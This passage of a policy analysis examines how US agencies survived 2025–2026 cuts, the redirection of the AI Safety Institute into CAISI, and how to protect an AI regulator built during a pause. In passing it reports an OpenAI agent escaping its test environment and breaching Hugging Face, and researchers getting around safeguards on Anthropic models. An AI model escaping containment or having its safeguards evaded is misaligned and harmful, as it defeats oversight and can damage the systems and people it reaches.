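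Where agencies reversed the cuts quickly, the harm would probably have come soon, and voters could have traced it to the cuts. The administration also did not want to end the work. It wanted safe nuclear weapons and cheaper eggs, and seems to have dismissed people without finding out what they did, so it lost little by reversing the mistake.

The nuclear case shows that work can be urgent without being popular. Probably few Americans could have named the agency, but it got its staff back without a coalition like Wiley's.

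Work that the administration opposed fared much worse. Demand from other agencies didn't save 18F. The government did not restore USAID, the foreign aid agency, although the State Department invited the agency's former employees to apply for 800 jobs doing work the department had taken over. Yet USAID's own leaders tried to stop a contractor from hiring former staff to help close the agency's programs.

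CISA, the cybersecurity agency, also suffered deep cuts, but it has a different problem. The people it protects may never know that they have something to lose, because when it does its job well, an attack doesn't happen.

Political support therefore seems to protect agencies better against careless cuts than against deliberate ones. That conclusion is tentative because Brookings selected its examples from reversals. A better test would list every type of work that agencies cut, record who objected, and compare what happened to each.

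### The return to hiring in 2026

By March 2026 the administration was hiring again. OPM director Scott Kupor told The Washington Post, in an interview that the Inquirer carried, "We probably have some skills that we now need to hire back."

Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, analyzed OPM's records through August. Permanent hiring rose from about 7,000 people a month in early 2026 to between 11,000 and 13,000 from May onward, but remained well below normal. Of the two dozen agencies that do most federal hiring, only the Justice Department and NASA had returned to their usual level. The table compares the first eight months of 2026 with the same months in a typical year from 2015 to 2024.

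| Group | Usual hires, January–August | Hires in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, permanent jobs | 112,000 | 76,000 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 28,600 | 22,000 |
| Treasury Department, permanent jobs | More than 6,000 | About 200 |
| Veterans' claims examiners | About 1,000 | 6 |
| IRS revenue agents | About 370 | 1 |
| Food inspectors | About 290 | 1 |

Late records will probably raise the government-wide total to about 82,000. About 2,600 claims examiners have left since January 2025, and the department has hired only 19. This is surprising because veterans are among the best-organized groups in the country. The department may need fewer examiners if software now does more of the work, but the losses suggest that even a well-organized group can't easily protect jobs its members don't see.

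The IRS started hiring tax examiners again after losing 31 percent of them in 2025. But 821 of the 822 it hired have temporary or term appointments, so this workforce could soon shrink again.

Few of the specialists who left seem to have returned, though no public data track them individually. The Partnership for Public Service's *The replacement gap* (2026) examined people who had taken the administration's paid resignation offer. By June 2026, it could match 20,557 of them to a new hire in the same occupation and the same part of the agency. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM disputed the findings, saying the same analysis showed that about 85 percent of those who left had not been replaced. These points can both be true, because agencies paid thousands of people to leave jobs that they then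 had to fill again, and left most of the other jobs empty.

The replacements joined an average of 1.4 pay grades below the people they replaced, which the Partnership treats as a loss of expertise. Some of the gap would exist in any year, because retirees are usually more senior than new hires. But experience takes time to rebuild. The IRS lost 4,566 customer service representatives through the resignation offer and could not fully train their replacements before the 2026 tax season. The average wait on its busiest phone line rose from 26 to 45 minutes.

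Newhouse (2026) reported in *Some former federal employees are still struggling to find the right fit* that, in October 2026, officials and lawmakers said some of the people who left were still looking for work that matched their skills. Agencies could perhaps have recovered more of their expertise by asking these people back.

### Scattered beneficiaries and organized opponents

A regulator has a harder time finding defenders than an agency that pays pensions. In its first five years, the CFPB obtained relief averaging about $440 per consumer, and many of those consumers may not have known which agency was responsible. A large lender can save far more through weaker enforcement, and it already employs lobbyists. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that people who each gain a little from a reform will rarely organize to defend it.

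A large majority of voters, including six in ten Republicans, favored tighter regulation of banks when the Dodd-Frank Act passed. Public support then declined and became more partisan, while the industry kept lobbying on the details. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the law. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed. Lobbying was one cause of the delays, but Congress had also divided the work among rival agencies, and Republicans had refused to increase the agencies' budgets much.

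Patashnik and Zelizer thought in 2013 that the CFPB might eventually become a trusted consumer advocate. But in 2025, the users who helped it most were the few who could sue. A small number of users with a legal right to a service may therefore protect a regulator better than millions who have benefited without noticing.

Regulated companies can also come to defend their regulator once they have spent heavily on compliance. But Patashnik and Zelizer describe banks as wanting a weaker law that kept enough oversight to give them cover. Such support may keep a regulator open while making it less useful.

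### When allies gain too much influence

An agency that depends on the goodwill of the companies it inspects has a reason to go easy on them. Carpenter's emphasis on varied support suggests a partial solution. A regulator with allies among insurers, unions, scientists and state officials as well as companies can risk annoying any one of them. But these groups will often want different things, and a small agency may spend much of its time trying to satisfy them all.

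Elected politicians may also lose control of an agency with strong allies. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the government's chief forester, persuaded Congress to transfer the national forests to his bureau, with help from women's clubs, conservation groups and ranchers. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not considered when it passed the law. His bureau mailed more than nine million circulars a year, and one politician complained that Pinchot was telling the public what to want. Conservationists may be glad that he won, but allies also helped the Post Office become a feared censor of material it considered immoral.

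A modern agency couldn't copy these campaigns in full, because federal law has restricted the use of public money to lobby Congress since 1919. It can still publish its findings, answer lawmakers' questions and do work that people value.

### What an agency can build in two years

An agency can start a useful service within two years, though that is too short a time to build a reputation like Wiley's. Medicare was running within a year of becoming law in 1965. Social Security started more slowly. Payroll taxes began in 1937, but monthly pensions were not planned until 1942. A separate program for poor older people paid benefits immediately and became more popular than Social Security. In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions up to 1940 and made them more generous.

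A new agency should give somebody something useful in its first months. A regulator could answer companies' compliance questions within days, or supply state officials with test results they can't produce themselves. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, recommend asking before a law passes whether the policy is likely to build or undermine its own support.

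A young agency should probably serve a few groups well before it tries to reach everyone. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to help about a dozen struggling cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money. Nobody received enough to care much about the program, and the government merged it into another a few years later.

An agency that offers services early and keeps a narrow focus could realistically have, after two years, several dozen organizations relying on its work and a few legislators in both parties who have seen it help their constituents. Some regulated companies would also have begun to invest in compliance. This support might be enough to reverse a careless cut, but probably not to stop a determined president.

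The service that wins an agency allies also has to depend on the agency's main work. Otherwise, a hostile director can keep the popular service and cut the rest. The CFPB's layoff plan of March 2026, for example, would have cut enforcement far more deeply than complaint handling. A regulator can reduce this risk by publishing inspection results that insurers, investors and customers use in their own decisions. If the inspections stopped, those groups would notice when the next results did not appear.

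## How the US AI Safety Institute was kept but redirected

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute had almost none of the protections that help an agency survive. It had no statute, and the Biden administration had created it 14 months earlier. Carpenter and Lewis's estimates imply an unusually high risk of closure for a second-year agency with no statute and a president from the other party. Yet his administration kept the institute open and changed its mission, output and reporting line. This makes the institute the closest American precedent for an AI regulator, although it has never had any power over the companies whose models it tests.

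### The cuts of early 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST that autumn, and companies could choose whether to cooperate with it. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but that did not close the institute, because the department had created it by its own decision. For the same reason, a new Commerce Secretary could easily have closed it.

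For a few weeks that looked likely. The institute's leader left in early February, and the administration did not include its staff in an international AI summit in Paris. Axios' *Scoop* then reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor program, which hands out money under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Axios described the institute as "gutted".

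In March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number forecast. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. According to Axios, none of the 73 were technical staff. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* also gives the figures of 73 and 42. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives the number who worked at the AI Safety Institute. At most, it was the 31 outside the CHIPS offices, and if Axios is right, none of them were the engineers and scientists who tested models.

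The reports don't explain why the cut was so much smaller than the forecast. Judge Alsup's first ruling against OPM came between the two and may have made NIST more cautious. But the ruling can't be the whole explanation, because NIST still went ahead with the 73 dismissals.

The law would have done little to prevent a larger cut. Anyone the institute had hired from outside government with a two-year probationary period was still on probation in March 2025. The administration could probably have dismissed most of the technical staff with a standard letter, as it did with many recruits from Biden's AI Talent Surge, but it apparently chose not to.

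### Why the administration kept it

The administration's later actions suggest it wanted the institute's work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the institute, by then renamed, bring AI experts into government, develop tests and standards, track progress in the field and share its findings. Congress provided up to $10 million for the center for fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested $27 million for 2027, partly to test Chinese models. These details come from IFP, a think tank that wants the center to have much more money. The administration had kept the Justice Department's probationary lawyers because it needed them, and it may have kept the institute's staff for the same reason. The plan and the budget request are only indirect evidence of what officials thought in March 2025, because both came later.

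Companies also had little reason to fight the institute, because it could not fine them, license them or delay their products. They had far less to gain from closing it than lenders had from weakening the CFPB. In 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The center had support from both parties in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had helped lead a bipartisan task force on AI, and MeriTalk reported that he based his plan to write the center into law on the task force's recommendations.

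The clearest difference between the institute and 18F is that the Trump administration had a use for the institute's work. The institute's low cost probably mattered less, since 18F was cheap too.

### A new name and a new mission

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mandate to put more emphasis on national security and AI developed abroad. The center later published research on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

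Much of the work stayed the same. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites two people familiar with the center who said it was still testing and studying the most advanced models, as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety. Only the institute's name and part of its mandate had changed, so by Lewis's definition it never ended.

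At that stage the redirection was mild and easy to defend. A new president may reasonably care more about Chinese AI than the last one did, and testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is safety work, whatever it is called.

The center stayed very small. It had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026: the $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimated that the center would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of its assigned work and $84 million to do all of it. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff.

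IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, the $15 million budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. The center therefore probably has a few dozen employees, unless other parts of the government pay for some of them.

### What changed in 2026

The leadership changed first. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. According to Transformer, people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head. The center still had no permanent leader in November.

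The center's influence was also limited. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licenses for two of its models, Mythos and Fable, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The center is part of that department and seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among Trump's advisers and several business leaders, in which the center's tests seem to have had little effect.

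On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for AI developers to work with federal agencies on national security testing. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the order ruled out requiring companies to get a license before releasing a model. It gave a central task to other agencies by directing the Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. These three officials would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

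CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not released it as of September 10. This makes it hard to judge how much of the testing the center will do. Transformer had heard that the center's role would be "crucial".

Also in June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. The center's publications had included comparisons of American and Chinese models that the administration's own allies found useful. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers, which can justify withholding particular findings but not all of them.

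One of those allies was Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina. In a letter of June 30, he praised the center's work on DeepSeek and asked the White House to let it publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Members of Congress asked more questions in August. The center had still not resumed publishing in November.

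This result counts against the idea that publishing findings protects a regulator. People who used the reports, including a senator from the president's own party, noticed when publication stopped, but their complaints did not bring the reports back within five months. Published findings might offer more protection if insurers or investors lost money without them, but the center had not been publishing reports long enough to create that dependence.

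The last change to become public was to the center's reporting line. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays an October report by the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

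These sources are all anonymous, but they include a White House official, a senior Commerce official and two people who have left the government, and their accounts broadly agree. Budd's letter also supports their accounts. He sent it to Kratsios and Cairncross, which suggests that by June he already thought the decision about publication was theirs. It is still unclear whether the three officials formally moved or only began taking instructions from the White House.

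By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" across the government, and the center's new name probably follows from that order.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The Mythos decision gives that argument some support, because the center's tests are of little use if nobody with power reads them. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Neither news report gives an example, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one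 while the assessments stay secret.

No law made the center independent, though the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its supporters therefore have no statute to invoke in court.

### What the two bills would prevent

Two proposals from 2026 would establish the center in statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the narrower one, which Obernolte introduced on June 18 with sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is much broader and also covers AI safety rules, jobs and cybersecurity. The table compares how far each would protect the center.

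| Form of reversal | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Prevents closure by the Commerce Secretary, for five years | Prevents closure by the Commerce Secretary, for three years |
| Hollowing out | Requires tests of AI models, but sets no minimum staff or number of tests | Adds fee income and a licensing job that companies would depend on |
| Redirection | Does little, since publishing test results is optional | Requires some public reports, but leaves the secretary free to choose the director |

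Both texts say that the secretary "shall" establish the center, so closing it early would take another act of Congress. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the center from political influence and stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. Transformer is right about abolition, but the insulation from political influence is doubtful, because almost everything that happened to the center in 2026 would still have been legal under the smaller bill. The secretary would appoint the director and could dismiss that person after four days. The director "may" publish the center's evaluations, so could also publish none.

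The smaller bill requires the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. If it had been law, the center would have taken part in the discussions about Mythos, though nobody would have had to follow its advice.

The bill would give the center little protection against being weakened. It authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The director would have to evaluate the most advanced AI systems but would also decide which systems count, so a director who wanted less work could define them narrowly. The secretary could hire at most 15 technical experts under the bill's special authority, which allows higher pay and bypasses the ordinary appointment rules.

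The bill also gives the center no regulatory power, so Congress would have to rewrite the law before the center could enforce anything. It bars every level of government from using information companies share with the center to regulate them. These limits should encourage companies to cooperate.

The broader draft would create something closer to a regulator. Large AI developers would have to publish safety plans, and outside auditors would check how well developers managed catastrophic risks. The center would license the auditors, review their reports and refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. Developers would need a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's advice. If a hostile director stopped issuing licenses, developers might be unable to comply with the law, which would give them a strong reason to complain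 and perhaps grounds to sue.

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. It also lets the center charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the money without a yearly vote. As at the CFPB, the fees would protect the center from Congress but not from its own director, who "may" collect them and so could decide not to.

Its rule on publication is stronger too. The center would have to issue regular reports summarizing the auditors' findings, though the director could redact them to protect trade secrets, national security or public safety. The rule covers the audits but not the center's own tests of AI models, so it would not have prevented the June 2026 halt for the model assessments. Participating state attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking the transparency rules, so some enforcement could continue even if the federal government lost interest.

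Neither text limits the reasons for firing the director. Congress could probably add such a limit even after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints and supervises looks more like an inferior officer than the head of an agency. The limit might have kept Burns in office, or at least made the White House give a reason for removing him, though it could be challenged in court.

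The expiry dates weaken both proposals. If the broader draft had become law at the end of 2026, its section on the center would have expired at the end of 2029, less than a year after the next inauguration. If enacted at the same time, the smaller bill would last until late 2031, covering most of the next presidential term.

The smaller bill has gone further in Congress. The House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap on technical experts, then withdrew both. Transformer explains that a House rule kept new bills from authorizing more than $20 million. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said he also favored more money. The U.S. House of Representatives'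 *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, prepared for the committee's meeting, may have changed other details of the June 16 text described here.

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a physics organization's bill tracker, still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action in mid-November. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first or add it to a larger law. The broader draft is further behind, as Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced it by the summer. Transformer reported that the draft had lost the support of most Democrats because of a provision overriding state AI laws, leaving it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Obernolte and Trahan have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

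## Protecting an AI regulator built during a pause

The center that tests AI models for the US government probably has a few dozen staff, and it has no power over the companies that build them. A pause in AI development would need a much larger body, with inspectors who could enter data centers and penalties that companies took seriously. The argument that such a regulator would be fragile runs as follows:

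1. A pause needs many inspectors quickly.
2. An agency that hires quickly has many staff whom a new government can easily dismiss.
3. A pause costs some powerful companies a lot of money, so they will back politicians who promise to end it, and those politicians may win an election.
4. The regulator could therefore lose its staff just as AI development resumes.

Nobody seems to have tested this argument directly, so anyone judging it has to reason from how other agencies have fared. The argument is worrying because of the timing in its last step. During a pause, inspectors mainly check that companies aren't training more capable models. Once development resumes, someone has to judge whether the new models are dangerous, which is harder.

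### Does a pause need fast hiring?

The number of inspectors needed to enforce a pause depends on what the pause forbids. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Large construction sites are hard to hide, so this ban would need relatively few inspectors. But companies could keep improving their models in the data centers they already had.

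A limit on the computing power used for training would go further. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that even a limit below what companies commonly use would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. The regulator would have to keep revising the limit, which would require specialists.

The most ambitious proposal, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines controls on AI chips with restrictions on research. Research is much harder to police than chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that companies could still run existing models for customers under such a treaty. Inspectors would therefore have to tell permitted from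 forbidden work inside the same company.

Technology could replace some inspectors. Under one set of proposals, each country would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding it. Engineers would still have to install the locks and check that nobody had bypassed them.

A regulator could also grow in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with risk assessments before large training runs, then tightening security, and adding data center audits only in a third phase. That order suits a gradual tightening of the rules, but a pause would need the audits near the start.

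Lawmakers may not allow much time either. One bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to begin testing advanced AI systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An agency could easily spend that long filling one job through open competition.

So the first step of the argument holds for any pause that restricts training or research. It is less clear that the regulator could find the people it needs. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by three former officials and policy specialists, calls people who can test advanced models the scarcest resource and notes that they increasingly work for private companies. A pause might ease the shortage by stopping some of them from doing their current jobs. But nearly all of those the regulator hired would be new to government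 and would start on probation.

### A regulator that grows to 1,000 people

Suppose a regulator has 300 staff at the end of its first year and 700 at the end of its second, and 8 percent leave each year. At the end of the second year, 276 of the first 300 are still there and the other 424 have joined within the past year. If everyone came from outside government, 61 percent of the staff are exposed under a one-year probation, and all of them are exposed under a two-year probation.

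The last two columns of the table show what happens if a third of the first 300 staff are experienced civil servants who keep their job protection when they move.

| End of year | Staff | One-year probation | Two-year probation | One-year, with 100 transfers | Two-year, with 100 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 700 | 61% | 100% | 61% | 87% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 36% | 75% | 36% | 75% |
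| 4 | 1,000 | 8% | 41% | 8% | 41% |

Under a one-year probation, the transfers reduce exposure only until the other first-year hires finish probation during the second year. To keep the benefit, the regulator would have to fill a third of its new jobs with experienced civil servants every year, or about 360 people over three years. The exposed share of staff at the end of year two would then be 40 percent under a one-year probation and 67 percent under a two-year one.

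The two-year figures for transfers are also optimistic, because two-year trial periods apply in the excepted service, where time in an earlier job counts only if that job was similar. A regulator that wants transfers to keep their protection should therefore hire them into the competitive service.

Few of these people would be AI specialists, since 100 transfers would outnumber the whole staff of the government's current testing center, but not all of them would need to be. Investigators who have enforced export controls could track chips, and experienced lawyers could write the rules. The regulator could also borrow staff who kept permanent jobs in their old agencies, but a new government could send them back at any time.

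The number of staff exposed depends most on when the government changes. If a hostile president takes office at the end of year two, 424 people are exposed under a one-year probation and 700 under a two-year one. At the end of year four, the figures are 80 and 408. The earlier date is the realistic one if Congress adopts a pause soon, because the next inauguration is in January 2029, when a regulator that began hiring in January 2027 would be two years old.

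Hiring earlier would also reduce exposure. If the agency had 500 people instead of 300 at the end of year one, and still had 700 at the end of year two, the share exposed at that point under a one-year probation would fall from 61 to 34 percent. Under a two-year probation it would stay at 100 percent. Higher turnover matters less. With the original hiring schedule and a one-year probation, if 16 percent of staff left each year instead of 8, the share exposed at the end of year two would rise only from 61 to 64 percent.

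Exposed employees may still keep their jobs. In 2025 roughly one in ten probationary employees received a dismissal letter. At that rate, this regulator would lose about 42 people at the end of year two if probation lasted one year. The specialists recruited through Biden's AI Talent Surge apparently fared much worse. A new government could also decline to certify the 424 newest staff as their probation ends, in which case all of them would be gone within a year.

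Paying for 1,000 people would be a problem under any president. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, they would cost $350 million a year. The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft would pay for about 285 of them, fewer than this regulator employs after its first year. Administrative staff would cost less, but the regulator would also have to pay for the computing needed to test models.

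### Would a pause's enemies outlast its friends?

A pause would hurt some AI companies more than others. A company that already had the best model might do well if it could keep selling it while rivals couldn't catch up. Younger companies, chip makers and investors in unfinished data centers would have more reason to fight the pause.

Even milder rules have met organized opposition. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft Great American AI Act. Some of those groups presumably wanted stronger rules, but an agency with critics on both sides has fewer defenders.

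The best reason to doubt the argument is that a pause would need broad support to happen at all. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and most laws need 60 votes there. A regulator that began with that much support might be safer than the CFPB, which many Republicans opposed from the start.

Some of the support seems to be forming. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organizations wrote to the Senate asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, which rarely campaign for the same things. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing that month for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Harvey Wiley's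 campaign for food and drug regulation had similarly mixed allies.

But these groups asked for regulation, a much smaller demand than a pause. Congress is also at an early stage. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety, about 6 percent of the House, including seven Republicans. Recent events also drive much of the concern, including the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. If a pause worked, such incidents might become rarer, and voters might wonder why they still needed it. Public support for bank regulation similarly faded after the financial crisis.

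That suggests the two dangers peak at different times. New staff are most exposed to dismissal in the first two or three years, while the memory of whatever caused the pause is still fresh. Support may weaken later, but by then most staff will have finished probation. The worst case is an early election after a narrow vote for the pause.

A long pause therefore weakens the argument's second step. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift their restrictions only after researchers had spent years solving problems of AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Under such a treaty, the regulator could be ten years old before development resumed. Probation would matter little by then, though the CFPB's experience shows that established staff can still lose their work and gradually leave.

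A president who ended the pause might still want to keep the regulator's staff. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, apparently because it had a use for model testing. Such a president could need testers to reassure allies or to find out whether foreign models were dangerous, and would then be more likely to redirect the regulator than to close it.

### What the current proposals would build

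Most current American proposals would regulate the release of new models, and few deal with a pause. They still show where Congress might put an AI regulator. Several would use an agency that already exists:

- The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on September 18, 2026, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release. According to Mills, the agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
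- A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.
- The Energy Department bill would use its test results to plan a permanent system. The text on Congress.wiki asks for recommendations on standards, certification, licensing and continuous monitoring.

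Two other proposals are similar. Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an outline for a SAFE AI Act, which includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power comes closest to a pause, though it would apply to particular models rather than the whole industry.

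The remaining ideas rely on private bodies. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, a private organization that oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the White House was soon reviewing a similar plan.

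*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so that companies could no longer pick a lenient auditor. Garcia and Siegel Singh offer the plan partly in response to *Trump v. Slaughter*, which they expect to bring more partisan influence over agencies.

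That makes theirs one of the few proposals to start from a problem of political control. The Council on Foreign Relations article is about what would keep a regulator trusted for decades. Its five open questions cover independence from industry, secrecy, legitimacy, access to models and talent, and the science of measurement, but not what happens when a new president wants to get rid of the regulator.

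### Nine ways to protect a regulator

Nobody seems to have compared how well the options would survive a change of government, so the ratings in the table are judgments based on what happened to the CFPB, 18F, the AI Safety Institute and other agencies.

| Option | Against abolition | Against hollowing out | Against redirection | Main cost | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute before staff | Strong | Weak | Weak | Possible delay | Sound, but Congress can repeal it |
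| Detailed duties | Some | Strong for listed work | Some | Duties go out of date | Sound, and courts can enforce them |
| Fee funding | Some | Some | Weak | Dependence on those who pay | Sound, but Congress can change it |
| Tenured transfers | None | Strong at first | Weak | Fewer AI specialists | Best in the competitive service |
| Home in an older agency | Some | Weak | Weak | Competes with the agency's other work | Sound |
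| Body modeled on FINRA | Some | Strong | Some | Industry influence | Partly unsettled |
| State regulators | Strong | Strong | Strong | Uneven rules and repeated work | Depends on Congress |
| Treaty duties | Some | Some | Some | Slow to negotiate | A president may be able to withdraw |
| End of pause depends on regulator | Some | Strong until the pause ends | Weak | May prolong the pause | Untested |

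### Preventing abolition

If Congress imposes the pause by law, the same law can create the regulator without adding delay. The regulator is at greater risk if the pause begins as a presidential order or an agreement with companies. By Mills's account, the Commerce Department lifted its export-license requirement for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable after 18 days. That may have been the right decision, but it shows how fast officials can undo a restriction they imposed themselves.

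The Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing AI models has the same weakness. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as a licensing system in practice, though outsiders don't know which models it covers. A later president could drop it without anyone outside the government noticing at first.

Placing the regulator inside an older agency would give it buildings, security clearances and experienced managers from its first day. It would do much less to protect the regulator politically, since USAID and the Institute of Education Sciences suffered severe cuts in 2025 despite their age. Protection seems to depend more on whether the new administration values the parent agency. A president who wants to restart AI development will probably still want a strong NSA, so testers there may keep their jobs. But the NSA works in secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell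 whether it had stopped testing models or started ignoring the results.

Some secrecy is unavoidable because a detailed test of a dangerous model produces dangerous information. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that careless handling of findings could turn the evaluator into an offshoot of the intelligence agencies, without their protections, while excessive caution could leave serious dangers unexamined.

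### Preventing hollowing out

A list of legal duties did the most to protect the CFPB's staff. A similar list would work unusually well during a pause, because much of the required work, such as inspecting data centers and registering advanced chips, would be easy to count.

The regulator's duties after a pause are harder to write into law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in a blueprint from OpenAI, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depended on methods that don't exist yet. If a law orders a regulator to test models for severe risks without an agreed test, a hostile director can run a weak one and claim to have complied. Congress could require the regulator to develop the tests and publish them before the pause ends.

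Fees have a similar timing problem. A charge on each new model would raise almost nothing during a pause, because companies wouldn't be releasing any. A levy on advanced chips or on sales of existing models would keep bringing in money. The clearinghouse's fees would be optional. That may be reasonable for a voluntary audit program, but it would work badly during a pause, because the companies that most disliked the pause could stop paying.

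Congress could also protect the staff by making the end of the pause depend on them. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill partly does this. Its ban on data centers could end only through a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium," and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban as lasting until national safeguards are in place. A stronger version would let development resume only when the regulator has, for example, 500 qualified staff and has tested its methods on existing models.

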